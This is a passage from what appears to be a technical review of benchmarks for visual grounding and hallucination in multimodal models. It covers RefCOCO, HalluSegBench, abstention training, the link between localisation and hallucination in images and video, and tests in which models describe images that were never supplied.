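The phrase "the one" doesn't tell the model which object to mark, yet the model found the target in 35 to 39% of cases on the older sets. Dong and colleagues suggest that models benefit from regularities in training data that came from the same source as the benchmark. Prominent targets may also help. The smallest targets are about 105 pixels across in RefCOCO and about 30 in Ref-Adv, so guessing the most conspicuous object may work better on RefCOCO. A shortage of distractors (other objects of the target's category) is a less likely explanation. Dong and colleagues criticise the older sets for having few,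 but by their own count RefCOCO averages 3.99 per image and Ref-Adv 4.01. Only RefCOCOg, at 1.64, has clearly fewer.

Shuffling the words turns "a red ball with yellow stripes" into "with yellow red ball stripes a". The model lost about a tenth of its correct answers this way on RefCOCO and almost three tenths on Ref-Adv. Word order matters more on Ref-Adv because rearranging the same words can often produce a description of the look-alike.

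The deletion test is less convincing. A language model rewrote each expression without one randomly chosen descriptor. Accuracy fell by 6.4 points on Ref-Adv and by 4.7 on RefCOCO, which Dong and colleagues take as evidence that Ref-Adv has far fewer shortcuts. But the tested model still found the target in 51.9% of the Ref-Adv cases. Either many of the descriptors weren't needed, or the model hadn't been using them properly.

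The model scored 92.7% on RefCOCO. On Ref-Adv, it scored 58.3% when it reasoned step by step before answering and 54.1% when it did not. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 59.1% on Ref-Adv with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o had the highest score, 63.7%, but it chose among numbered objects that segmentation software had marked for it, and it had also written many of the expressions. The models often marked the look-alike instead of the object described. This is a different failure from inventing an object, although a model that confuses two buses may then say false things about the one it was asked about.

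Newer models do better. On a public subset of 1,142 cases, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 54.0% and Qwen3.5-397B, from 2026, scored 68.0%. A version of the newer model with 27 billion parameters scored 67.3%, so size mattered little within that family. Sato, Sanda and colleagues (2026), in *FORUM*, report 65.1% for the later Qwen3.6-35B, which scored 87.8% on RefCOCO+. They also combined it with two models from other developers and chose the region that most of the three agreed on. This raised accuracy only to 69.8%, because in 72% of the remaining failures none of the three had found the target.

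Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni, one of the three, scored 51.5% at an IoU threshold of 0.5 but 9.5% at 0.75, so it often found the right object but drew a loose box around it.

Sato and colleagues also found that a model can repeatedly mark the same wrong object. In 39 cases, Qwen3.5-27B gave consistent boxes in at least seven of eight attempts, but neither of two other models agreed. It was right in a third of these cases, compared with 85% when it was consistent and at least one other model agreed.

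### Errors in the labels

Some of the remaining errors on the older sets come from wrong labels. According to Dong and colleagues, Ref-L4, a 2024 benchmark with longer expressions, corrects label noise in those sets. When a model scores above 90%, even a few percent of wrong labels could account for a large part of its apparent failures, so a lead of one or two points on RefCOCO is weak evidence of a better model.

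Longer expressions also reveal differences between systems that score similarly on RefCOCO. *RefBench-PRO* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared Grounding DINO, a specialised object detector, with multimodal models. The detector averaged 86.6% on the three RefCOCO sets but 41.8% on Ref-L4. Ovis2.5-9B, an open multimodal model, scored about 90% on both. Extra detail need not make the task harder for a model that can follow long text, because the detail offers more ways to find the target.

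### When the target is always present

Every expression in RefCOCO, Ref-L4 and Ref-Adv has a target in the image, so a model that returns no box is always wrong, while any box has some chance of being right. A model with only a 5% chance of picking the right object will get about five of 100 queries right if it always draws a box, and none if it abstains. Because these tests include no queries about missing objects, they don't penalize a model that would draw a box even when the object is absent.

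*Teaching MLLMs to Say No* (Yang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) points out that training on similar data has the same bias. A model trained this way may learn that an instruction to mark something always calls for a box.

### Queries about objects that are not there

gRefCOCO, a 2023 extension of RefCOCO, includes expressions that refer to several objects or to none. For an expression with no target, the model is right only if it returns no box. Researchers report the share of such expressions that it gets right, called no-target accuracy, and an overall score that also requires every real target to have a matching box and allows no extra boxes.

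Yang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a no-target accuracy of 6.4% on gRefCOCO's validation set. The newer Qwen3-VL-4B reached 77.2%, and the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B reached 65.7%. On FineCops-Ref, where the absent target often differs from a real object only in an attribute or a relation, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 58.3% and Qwen3-VL-235B scored 51.6%.

Yet both Qwen3-VL models scored 0% on the no-target questions in *GroundingME* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025). Both the prompts and the queries were different. *GroundingME* uses long descriptions, with a median of 40 words, and its no-target questions describe a real object with some details changed. Most of the 25 models Li and colleagues tested never abstained on these questions, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, abstained on 7%. High no-target accuracy on gRefCOCO therefore doesn't mean a model will notice a subtle mistake in a description.

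Models sometimes identified a mismatch between the description and the image but drew a box anyway. One description in *GroundingME* was of a fair-haired child in a long-sleeved white shirt and black trousers, but the only similar child in the photograph wore short sleeves and blue shorts. In one attempt, Qwen3-VL-235B listed the mismatches and correctly returned no box. In another, it listed the same mismatches, suggested that the description might be wrong, and boxed the child. The second response might help a user who had misremembered the clothes, as long as the model also mentioned the difference, but a score based only on the box can't give credit for mentioning it.

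FP-RefCOCO adds false-premise queries, which refer to absent objects, to the three RefCOCO sets. It scores a model on whether it correctly detects whether the object is present and on the cumulative IoU of its masks. *Counterfactual Segmentation Reasoning* (Li, Juvekar and colleagues, 2025) tested several segmentation models on FP-RefCOCO.

| Model | Presence, FP-RefCOCO | Presence, FP-RefCOCO+ | Presence, FP-RefCOCOg | Mask score, FP-RefCOCO |
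|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-7B | 51.4% | 51.3% | 51.3% | 44.0 |
| Seg-Zero | 51.4% | 51.3% | 51.3% | 44.5 |
| VisionReasoner | 51.4% | 51.3% | 51.3% | 39.2 |
| SESAME | 79.8% | 80.0% | 81.8% | 57.9 |
| RobustSeg | 83.4% | 83.0% | 84.2% | 59.6 |

The first three models differ in design but have almost identical presence scores, probably because each returned a mask for nearly every query and the object was present in about 51% of queries. Their mask scores differ because those also depend on how well each model outlines the objects that are present. Training for both SESAME and RobustSeg included false-premise queries.

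### Learning to abstain too often

Such training can make a model abstain when it should not. Yang and colleagues used several methods to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 queries with a target and 1,000 without. The third column of the table gives the published overall score on FineCops-Ref, where queries with a target outnumber those without by three to one. The last column, calculated from the first two, shows what the score would be with equal numbers of each.

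| Training | Right box when present | Right abstention when absent | Overall, 3 to 1 | Overall, 1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6% | 5.3% | 56.4% | 39.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 30.1% | 95.4% | 46.4% | 62.8% |
| GRPO | 56.9% | 80.0% | 62.5% | 68.5% |
| RC-GRPO | 69.6% | 61.1% | 67.4% | 65.4% |

Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the correct answers, almost eliminated false boxes, but the model then found fewer than a third of the real targets. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same query, did less damage to the model's ability to find real targets. Yang and colleagues' own variant, RC-GRPO, subtracts a point for abstaining when a target exists and gives less weight to queries without one.

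In the last two columns, RC-GRPO scores higher than GRPO when three quarters of the queries have a target and lower when half do. Yang and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that a higher overall score means a "strictly superior model". Which model is better depends on how often users ask for things that aren't there and on how much harm each kind of error does.

Training a model to abstain also transfers poorly to harder images. In *GroundingME*, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on RefCOCOg expressions, some of which they had altered so that they matched nothing in the image. Its accuracy on new altered expressions rose from 30.5% to between 83.5% and 97.3%, depending on how many altered examples the training included. On the *GroundingME* queries without a target, accuracy rose only from 0% to 27.9% at best, while accuracy on the other queries fell from 38.8% to 33.0% or less.

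### HalluSegBench: replacing the object

FP-RefCOCO changes the query but not the photograph. HalluSegBench, by Li, Juvekar and colleagues, also changes the photograph. It has 3,673 pairs of images, made from photographs in RefCOCO and ReasonSeg. In each pair, GPT-4o replaced one object with a similar one from another category and was instructed to keep everything else the same. People then discarded flawed edits. About half of the pairs are for training. Of the rest, 1,340 test referring expressions and 399 test reasoning queries.

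In one pair, a yellow taxi replaces a blue bus. This gives four combinations of image and query:

| Image | Query | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with the bus | "blue bus" | Mask of the bus |
| Original, with the bus | "yellow taxi" | Empty mask |
| Edited, with the taxi | "blue bus" | Empty mask |
| Edited, with the taxi | "yellow taxi" | Mask of the taxi |

Li, Juvekar and colleagues use two kinds of score. The first kind compares the model's IoU in the ordinary case with its overlap in the two cases that call for an empty mask:

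textual difference = IoU of the "blue bus" mask with the bus − IoU of the "yellow taxi" mask with the bus (both in the original image)

visual difference = IoU of the "blue bus" mask with the bus in the original − IoU of the "blue bus" mask with the taxi in the edited image

A larger difference is better. Suppose a model's mask for "blue bus" has an IoU of 0.80 with the bus. If the model masks nearly the same area for "yellow taxi", and that mask has an IoU of 0.75 with the bus, the textual difference is only 0.05. If it returns an empty mask for "yellow taxi", the difference is 0.80.

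The quality of the ordinary masks limits these difference scores. A model with an IoU of 0.55 in the ordinary case can't score above 0.55, even if it always abstains correctly when the object is replaced. A second model with an ordinary IoU of 0.90 would score higher, at 0.60, even if it wrongly marked the replacement with an average IoU of 0.30. The scores also don't penalize a mask that falls somewhere else, such as on the road, because it doesn't overlap the bus or the taxi.

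The second kind, the Confusion Mask Score, does count such pixels:

score = (α|C| + |N|) ÷ (α|M|)

M is the true mask of the confusing object, the one actually present in the image. C is the part of the model's mask that overlaps this object, N is the rest of the model's mask, and the vertical bars mean the number of pixels. Li, Juvekar and colleagues set α to 3, so a pixel on the confusing object counts three times as much as one elsewhere. Lower scores are better, and an empty mask scores 0.

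Suppose the bus covers 10,000 pixels. Asked for the yellow taxi, the model masks 8,000 pixels of the bus and 1,500 pixels of road. The score is (3 × 8,000 + 1,500) ÷ (3 × 10,000), or 0.85. If all 9,500 pixels were on the road, the score would be 9,500 ÷ 30,000, or 0.32. The score has no upper limit. A mask that covers the whole bus and 30,000 pixels of background scores 2.

An average score of 0.30 can therefore mean that the model masks the whole wrong object in 30% of images or a small part of it in every image. Incomplete masks also lower the score, which makes the model look better, and a model that always returns an empty mask gets a perfect 0. That model would also score 0 on the IoU differences, where 0 is a very bad result, so readers need to consider both kinds of score together.

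### Results for nine segmentation models

The table gives the Confusion Mask Scores of six of the nine models that Li, Juvekar and colleagues tested in 2025. "Original" means a query about the replacement object on the unedited image, and "edited" means a query about the original object after GPT-4o replaced it.

| Model | Referring, original | Referring, edited | Reasoning, original | Reasoning, edited |
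|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-7B | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| GLaMM-7B | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Seg-Zero | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| VisionReasoner | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| SESAME-7B | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| RobustSeg | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

Seg-Zero and VisionReasoner, two 2025 models trained by reinforcement learning, write out their reasoning before they mark an object. They did worse than LISA-7B in three of the four columns and better in the one for referring expressions on edited images.

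Seg-Zero and VisionReasoner had lower textual IoU differences than LISA-7B, but higher visual ones. With referring expressions, the visual difference was 0.53 for Seg-Zero, 0.48 for VisionReasoner and 0.28 for LISA-7B. With reasoning queries, it was about 0.30 for Seg-Zero and VisionReasoner and 0.24 for LISA-7B, even though the first two had worse Confusion Mask Scores in the same situation. This may be because they draw better masks when the object is present, which raises the difference, or because they mask more of the background when the object is absent, which only the confusion score measures.

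Li, Juvekar and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning may make a model rely more on what it expects from text and less on the image. Their results can't establish this, or show that reinforcement learning was responsible, because the models also differ in design and training data. Testing either idea would require versions of one model that differ only in whether they reason before answering, or only in how they were trained. It is also unclear how much any of these models had learned about absent objects. In their results, Li, Juvekar and colleagues list Seg-Zero and VisionReasoner among the models explicitly trained against hallucination, but in discussing FP-RefCOCO they attribute the two models' low scores to a lack of training examples with absent objects.

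RobustSeg, which Li, Juvekar and colleagues trained on all four combinations of image and query, had the lowest confusion scores. Its training pairs came from the benchmark's own training set and had the same kind of edits, so some of its advantage may come from familiarity with them. Its lead was also much smaller on edited images. With reasoning queries on those images, it scored 0.399 and GLaMM-7B scored 0.402, although GLaMM's developers had not trained it specifically to avoid hallucination. RobustSeg's gains on FP-RefCOCO are better evidence that the training works beyond these edits, but it also trained on examples from that dataset's training set.

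Li, Juvekar and colleagues conclude that models hallucinate more when the image changes than when the query does. The average confusion scores support this, at 0.62 for edited images and 0.40 for original ones. The average IoU differences are much closer, at 0.40 for a changed image and 0.42 for a changed query. The edited images also introduce errors. An automatic tool, Grounded SAM, drew the true masks for the replacement objects, and if it outlined a taxi too tightly, the same wrong mask from the model would get a higher confusion score. Edits in general may also alter more than the intended object.

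Reasoning queries make the correct answer less certain. In one pair, the original image has a barrel, which fits a query about storing wine, and the edited image has a footstool, which fits a query about resting one's feet. The expected response to the second query on the original image is an empty mask, but a person could reasonably rest their feet on a barrel, so marking the barrel may be a sensible answer.

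### What a mask says about a text answer

A mask in response to "mark the toaster" implies that the image contains a toaster, and a user may well take it that way. But the instruction already assumed that a toaster was there, so the same model might not mention one when describing the image or answer yes when asked whether there is one.

Gao, Li and colleagues tested this difference on queries about absent objects. They first asked models to draw a box if the object existed, then asked for a yes or no instead. Qwen3-VL-8B correctly drew no box for 15.8% of the queries, but correctly answered no to 64.2%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the figures were 3.1% and 55.1%. If both versions used the same queries, Qwen3-VL-8B must have drawn a box for an object it said was absent in at least 48% of them. Its yes-or-no answers were still poor, since a coin flip would get half of them right.

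Training a model to withhold boxes may also leave its text answers unchanged. Yang and colleagues' method raised correct abstention on FineCops-Ref from 5.3% to 61.1%, but raised the POPE score only from 83.6 to 83.7. The two tests differ in content as well as format, because POPE covers whole objects, while most training descriptions with no matching target had a wrong attribute, relation or word order.

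A model can also get low box scores because it has had little training in writing coordinates. On the *RefBench-PRO* queries that have a target, GPT-5 averaged 26.1% over a range of IoU thresholds and Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 71.4%. Gao, Li and colleagues attribute the advantage of open models to training on localisation. GPT-5's low score is therefore weak evidence about how well it would describe the same images.

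A correct mask helps narrow down the cause of a false statement. If a model masks the kettle accurately but wrongly says that it is blue, it was able to find the kettle, so the mistake about its colour probably has another cause. A mask score alone can't show how often such mistakes happen, or whether better localisation goes with fewer false statements. To study either, researchers have to collect masks and text answers about the same objects.

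## Whether better localisation goes with fewer hallucinated answers

A common argument for training models to draw boxes and masks is that it should also make their answers more truthful. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit describe one version, in which a model that commits to a place in the image ties its words to what is there. The argument is that a model has to find evidence of a kettle to box one, and that it will use the same skill when it writes about the kitchen, leaving out a toaster if it looks for one and finds none. If so, developers who train models to localise, or who select the models that do it best, should get fewer false statements.

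A model that localises objects well may still hallucinate. Many models draw boxes for absent objects, so a box does not prove that the model found evidence. A model may also be able to localise objects but not use that ability when it writes a caption, or it may fail to find an object and mention it anyway.

### A controlled training test

In *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?*, Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2024) trained models that differed only in whether their training included localisation. They used three small open language models: Vicuna 1.5, Llama 3 and Phi-3. The base versions learned from 400,000 short captions, 23,000 long ones and 170,000 yes-or-no questions. Other versions also learned from 640,000 referring-expression examples (the model gives a box for a phrase, or a phrase for a box), from 150,000 captions with a box for each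 object mentioned, or from both.

The researchers then counted false objects in ordinary captions, using a version of CHAIR-i that matches words by meaning. They used COCO photographs and also Objects365, a collection with 365 object categories that was not in the training data. These are the results for Vicuna:

| Training added to the base | Correct boxes, RefCOCO | False objects, COCO | False objects, Objects365 | Listed objects mentioned, Objects365 |
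|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.7% | 12.4% | 27.4% |
| Captions with boxes | – | 3.1% | 12.6% | 26.2% |
| Referring expressions | 61.9% | 3.4% | 12.9% | 27.0% |
| Both | 73.7% | 3.6% | 12.6% | 26.3% |

Adding captions with boxes to the training on referring expressions raised box accuracy by almost 12 points but barely changed the share of false objects. That share fell most for Llama 3 on Objects365, from 14.5% to 12.5% with both kinds of training, though the model's FaithScore, which checks a caption claim by claim, got slightly worse.

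Geigle and colleagues tested models on yes-or-no questions from POPE and two similar sets that they made from Objects365. In all 12 comparisons, training on referring expressions lowered accuracy on the random version, where absent objects are chosen at random, and raised it on the adversarial version, where absent objects are plausible. For Llama 3, on Objects365 categories that COCO lacks, accuracy fell from 78.5% to 70.5% on the random version and rose from 58.2% to 64.6% on the adversarial version. This pattern would be expected if the training made the models less likely to say yes, because they would miss more objects that were present but wrongly report fewer absent ones where that error had been common. The adversarial gains therefore look more like a shift towards answering no than better use of the image.

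The skill might still help if the model has to use it, so Geigle and colleagues asked the trained models to draw a box around each object as they wrote a caption. On Objects365, the share of false objects fell in all eight comparisons, by at most 2.4 points, but coverage of the listed objects also fell by 2 to 4 points. On COCO, the share of false objects rose in five of the eight comparisons. When captioning a painting, a model invented a woman and drew a box for her. In another caption, a model put a well-placed box around a rhinoceros but called it an elephant.

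Geigle and colleagues conclude that there is no causal link between better localisation and less hallucination. Their results support only the narrower claim that learning to localise did not reduce hallucination in small models with a modest amount of training. The captions were about ten words long and mentioned fewer than two listed objects on average, which leaves little room for hallucination. Geigle and colleagues acknowledge that a benefit might appear with more localisation training.

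### Later training studies

Some later results are more favourable. *Multimodal Thinking with Renderable Programs* (2026) used 30,000 questions about particular objects to train models to write short programs that draw a visible box on the image. Compared with plain fine-tuning, this raised the POPE score from 61.2 to 69.4 for LLaVA-NeXT, from 81.9 to 83.8 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 82.3 to 84.8 for InternVL3-8B. Each figure is a single POPE score, and Geigle and colleagues' results are a reason to report the random and adversarial versions separately.

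*PostAlign* (2025) reports that training with boxes and masks improved a model's performance, and that the full method substantially reduced false objects and attributes. But the full method also teaches the model to reject false premises, which could reduce hallucination on its own, so the overall reduction is weak evidence that better localisation helps.

Localisation can also make a model too confident. *GroundSight* (2025) added two kinds of localisation to a system that looks up information before it answers questions about images. A separate object detector lowered accuracy by nearly five points and left the hallucination rate about the same. Prompting the model to pick out the relevant region before answering raised both accuracy and hallucination, the latter because the model became less likely to answer "I don't know". A user who can't check the answers might prefer the system without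 this step.

### Models that must mark their evidence

If localisation worked as a check, models that mark the right evidence should also answer better. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded Chain-of-Thought for Multimodal Large Language Models*, had 12 open models answer 994 questions and then box the object the answer was about. Box accuracy ranged from 0% to 64%, and answer accuracy only from 64% to 76%. The correlation between the two, calculated from the published averages, is 0.08. LLaVA-OneVision-72B had the highest answer accuracy, 75.7%, but drew correct boxes for 16.5% of the questions.

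Wu and colleagues also reversed the order, so that the models had to draw the box before answering. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's box accuracy rose from 39.6% to 75.4%, but its answer accuracy fell from 74.8% to 9.6%. It got only 23% of the yes-or-no questions right, far below chance, so it probably failed to give a usable answer after writing coordinates. The experiment therefore shows that instructing a model to locate first doesn't guarantee a checked answer, but it doesn't show that locating first worsens a model's perception.

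Wu and colleagues report that training models to give a box at every step of their reasoning made boxes and answers agree much more often. They treat disagreement as a sign of hallucination, but a correct answer with a wrong box is not a hallucination as defined earlier. *MagiC* (2025) reviewed 100 failures from 15 models and describes models that found the right details but cited unrelated boxes for them in their reasoning.

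Questions about absent things test the last step of the argument most directly. Nasr Azadani, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VISTAQA*, ask for a written answer and a mask of the evidence. In 314 of their 1,157 questions there is no such evidence, and the right response is to say so and return an empty mask. Their joint score for a question is

score = √(max(answer, 0.1) × max(mask, 0.1))

On these 314 questions, the answer and the mask each count as 1 or 0, so a response scores 1 if both are right, 0.32 if only one is right, and 0.1 if neither is. The published averages are then enough to calculate how often both were right, which gives the last two columns below. In each of these systems, a general model wrote the answer and a text prompt, and SAM3, a separate segmentation program, used the prompt to draw the mask.

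| Model | Correct answer | Empty mask | Empty mask when the answer was right | Empty mask when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 55.7% | 70.7% | 90% | 47% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 61.8% | 55.7% | 73% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 with thinking | 39.2% | 67.2% | 81% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 | 40.8% | 92.0% | 91% | 92% |

An empty mask is a useful sign that the answer is right for the Qwen models, but not for Gemini 3, which left the mask empty and still answered wrongly in 55% of its responses. Some of these empty masks may have come from SAM3 or from a tendency to leave masks empty, because Gemini 3's masks averaged an IoU of only 14% when the evidence was present. Yet it answered those questions with 70.3% accuracy, the highest of the 14 systems that Nasr Azadani and colleagues tested.

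### Showing the model where to look

These comparisons don't show whether location matters at all. A more direct test is to give the model the right location and see whether its answer improves. Mundra, Mondal and colleagues (2026) did this in *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?*, using crowded scenes where each target is surrounded by an average of about 48 other objects of the same category. A typical question describes one bottle among many by its handle, shelf and rack, then asks about one of its attributes. GPT-5 was the best model on real photographs, with 52.8% of its answers correct, compared with 89.3% for people.

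When the researchers replaced the description with an outline drawn on the target, every model improved, by 6.0 to 25.5 points and 15.5 on average. The gain was larger for more complicated descriptions. So locating the wrong object does cause some of the false answers. But no model scored above about 65% even with the target marked, although the mark may have made some details harder to see. Some details are also much harder to identify than others. With ordinary descriptions, the models got a pillow's type wrong 26% of the time and its colour 78%.

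Mundra and colleagues also let seven models choose a region themselves and then answer from an enlarged crop of it. All seven improved, by 0.9 to 16.9 points. Localisation here changes what the model sees before it answers, whereas in Geigle and colleagues' captions the box was only additional output.

### Changing what a video agent sees

In long videos, a model's input depends even more on localisation. In *Beneath the Scores*, Gong and colleagues studied three open video agents. VideoMind and EVA choose a time span to examine before they answer. Video-R1, which has no separate localisation stage, served as a control.

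Gong and colleagues first compared accuracy on CG-Bench, a set of questions about long videos, where EVA scored 40.2%, VideoMind 38.4% and Video-R1 35.3%. EVA scored highest but had the poor results on VideoHallucer and ELV-Halluc described earlier, which they take as evidence that strong grounding does not imply less hallucination. However, CG-Bench accuracy measures whether answers are correct, not how well a model locates the evidence. VideoMind located the evidence better than EVA, with an average IoU of 7.1% against 4.5%, and also did better on VideoHallucer, with 46.8% of pairs right against 39.1%. On ARGUS, EVA had a slightly lower hallucination cost than VideoMind. Three systems are too few to show whether better localisation goes with fewer hallucinated answers.

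The interventions are much stronger evidence. Gong and colleagues took 2,522 CG-Bench questions with marked evidence and replaced the span the agent would have used, leaving the rest of the system unchanged. Including further tests on the frames and the width of the span, they did 60,008 runs. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| What the agent received | EVA | VideoMind | Video-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
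| The correct span | 46.6% | 49.3% | 47.2% |
| The span it chose itself | 34.1% | 35.9% | – |
| The whole video | 27.0% | 34.8% | 33.3% |
| A random span of the correct length | 29.0% | 31.4% | 30.6% |
| A span from the longest stretch without evidence | 27.2% | 30.6% | 30.7% |

In all three systems, accuracy was 17 to 18 points higher with the correct span than with a random one. The question and the rest of the system stayed the same, so the difference is an effect of location. The spans EVA chose itself gained 5.0 of the possible 17.6 points, and VideoMind's gained 4.5 of 17.9, or about a quarter of what a perfect locator would gain. VideoMind did barely better with its own span than with the whole video. As with the marked objects, the right location was not enough, since all three systems still got more than half of the questions wrong when given the correct span.

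Gong and colleagues then kept the correct span but either dropped some of the frames inside it or replaced them with frames from at least a minute away in the same video, keeping the original time labels. Dropping three quarters of the frames lowered EVA's score by 5.7 points and Video-R1's by 1.7, but neither drop is clearly different from zero. Replacing the same share lowered the scores by 6.7 and 4.3 points. The researchers conclude that wrong evidence hurts more than missing evidence. The direction makes sense, because a replacement removes a useful frame and adds a misleading one, but the difference between replacing and dropping frames was only 1.0 point for EVA and 2.6 for Video-R1, with wide margins of error.

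They also describe the effect of location as about four times that of damaging the frames, but that ratio depends on how much the frames are damaged. A random span usually contains none of the evidence, whereas a correct span with half of its frames removed still contains much of it.

### Why a useful span can have a low IoU

The spans did not have to be precise. On 300 of the questions, Gong and colleagues widened the correct span around its centre. For evidence lasting 10 seconds, the median in these videos, the table shows the resulting IoU and how many of 32 evenly spaced frames would still show the evidence. The accuracies in the top row come from all 2,522 questions.

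| Span | IoU | Frames with evidence | EVA | VideoMind | Video-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds (exact) | 10/10 = 1.00 | 32 | 46.6% | 49.3% | 47.2% |
| 20 seconds | 10/20 = 0.50 | 16 | 45.7% | 50.3% | 46.7% |
| 40 seconds | 10/40 = 0.25 | 8 | 46.7% | 46.7% | 44.3% |
| 80 seconds | 10/80 = 0.125 | 4 | 43.3% | 46.0% | 45.0% |
| 160 seconds | 10/160 = 0.06 | 2 | 38.7% | 45.3% | 39.3% |

When the span was eight times the correct length, IoU fell by seven eighths and accuracy by about two to three points. With only 300 questions, the margin of error is five or six points either way, so a small real loss is possible. But even with 80-second spans, the agents did far better than with a random span, presumably because a few frames of the right moment are often enough.

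Average IoU can therefore rank the less accurate of two agents higher. Suppose one agent always picks an 80-second span that contains the 10 seconds of evidence. Its average IoU is 0.125. Another picks exactly the right 10 seconds for 20% of the questions and misses completely on the rest, so its average IoU is 0.20. If agents answer 45% of questions correctly when they see the evidence and 30% when they don't, the first agent gets 45% right and the second gets 0.2 × 45% + 0.8 × 30%, or 33%. Gong and colleagues recommend checking whether the chosen span contains the evidence at a practical width, which would rank the first agent higher.

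Boxes on photographs may not work the same way. In GAVEL, the test in which models draw a box around the evidence of a caption error, Gao and colleagues found that most models' boxes were typically about the right size. Many of the low scores therefore come from boxes in the wrong place, which would still be wrong under a more lenient rule about width.

### How much an answer depends on location

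Gong and colleagues also asked whether existing scores predict how much an agent's answers depend on location. They defined this sensitivity as

sensitivity = accuracy with the correct span − accuracy with a random span

For EVA, the difference is 46.6 − 29.0, or 17.6 points. Across nine configurations (the three agents with 16, 32 or 64 frames each), the correlations between this difference and scores on ARGUS, VideoHallucer and a temporal benchmark ran from −0.17 to 0.25. With only nine configurations, the plausible range for one of these correlations was −0.75 to 0.60, so the comparison can't rule out even a strong relationship.

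The results for individual questions draw on more data. EVA and VideoMind were each more likely to answer correctly when they found more of the evidence. In a separate analysis of 3,000 CG-Bench questions, VideoMind got 44.9% right when its span had an IoU of at least 0.1 and 34.6% right otherwise. For the 240 questions that CG-Bench classes as hallucination questions, the figures were 59.0% and 38.8%. But good localisation on a question did not predict that the answer would change if the agent saw a random span instead.

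These findings are compatible with the large effect of the correct span. Suppose one question about a cookery video asks the colour of the cook's apron and another asks what she adds last. She wears the apron throughout, so the first question can be answered from almost any span, but the second can be answered only from the end. An agent may locate the evidence equally well for both, even though only the second answer depends on it. The intervention measures that dependence, while overlap measures only how well the agent found the annotated moment.

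The main outcome is accuracy, but a wrong answer is not always a hallucination, and a correct answer can still contain one. Gong and colleagues used an automatic checker, DR.V, to test whether sampled frames supported the agents' answers. On DR.V-Bench, which uses a different set of videos, the checker flagged 42% to 65% of the correct answers as lacking enough support. These answers may be lucky guesses or may include false details around a correct conclusion. The checker may also have missed support that lay between the sampled frames. On CG-Bench, it flagged almost every answer as hallucinated, and its score barely changed when the correct span raised accuracy by about 17 points. The interventions therefore show that the correct span reduces errors, but not how much it reduces unsupported statements. They also cover only one version each of three open agents and questions from a single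 benchmark. Results may differ on shorter videos, such as those in DR.V-Bench, where the agents' own spans were no better than the whole video.

Measures of how much a model's output depends on the image or video are more consistently related to hallucination than localisation scores are. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* grouped the words of captions by how strongly each depended on the image, and found that the share of hallucinated words fell steadily as dependence rose, although the measure was only modestly good at identifying individual errors. *Grounding or Guessing?* (2025) found that machine translations of sign language videos into text also contained fewer hallucinations the more they drew on the video. This relationship was stronger in systems that translate without glosses, the written labels for individual signs that give other systems a second source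 of information. Both results are correlations, and a blurred or difficult input could lower dependence and also cause hallucinations.

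## Tests that remove or edit the image

Researchers can check whether an answer depends on an image by removing or editing the image and asking the same question again. If the answer stays the same when the evidence for it is gone or reversed, the answer did not depend on that evidence.

Editing an image to contradict the likely guess is a stricter test than removing the image. Suppose a model says that the hob in a kitchen photograph has four burners, and gives the same answer without the photograph. It may have counted the burners the first time and guessed the second, since most hobs have four. The repeated answer shows only that the model could give it without the photograph. If an editor adds two burners, as in the earlier example, only a model that counts will answer "six". But a model that tries to count may miss the new burners and answer "four", just as a model that guesses would.

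### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions that presuppose an image, such as one about the type of fracture visible in a chest X-ray, and sent them to models without any image. The set, called Phantom-0, has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including skin lesions, satellite views and licence plates. GPT-5 judged whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses that did neither.

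The tested models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all among the leading models of late 2025. On average, they confidently described nonexistent images more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate reading "BYR 3342" and counted ninety-eight people in a crowd. Asked what tissue was on a microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models.

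The models' answers mentioned the missing image more often in the companies' own chat apps than through the programming interfaces that developers use. But when the message included the line "Number of attachments: 1", the apps answered as if an image were there about as often as the interfaces did. A similar line was used in a test that asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, 200 times per kind, with no image attached. It gave diseases much more often than normal findings, and some were urgent, such as heart attacks and melanoma. Because the prompt falsely indicated that an image was attached, these results don't show how often a model would invent a diagnosis after an ordinary failed upload.

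Asadi and colleagues distinguish mirages from hallucinations because in a mirage the model invents the whole image rather than just a detail in it. Mirages are still hallucinations under the definition given earlier, since the model presents them as claims about an input that does not support them.

OpenAI includes a similar test in its system cards, which describe the safety testing of its models. It removes the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, and measures how often the model answers anyway. In the GPT-5 card, from August 2025, OpenAI reports that its older model o3 answered 87% of the time and the reasoning version of GPT-5 answered 9% of the time. It had trained GPT-5 on tasks with missing inputs and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them.

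The improvement didn't last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) reports results for the next two reasoning models, separating prompts by how strictly they specify the form of the answer.

| Model | Strict output format | Lenient output format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34.3% | 34.1% |
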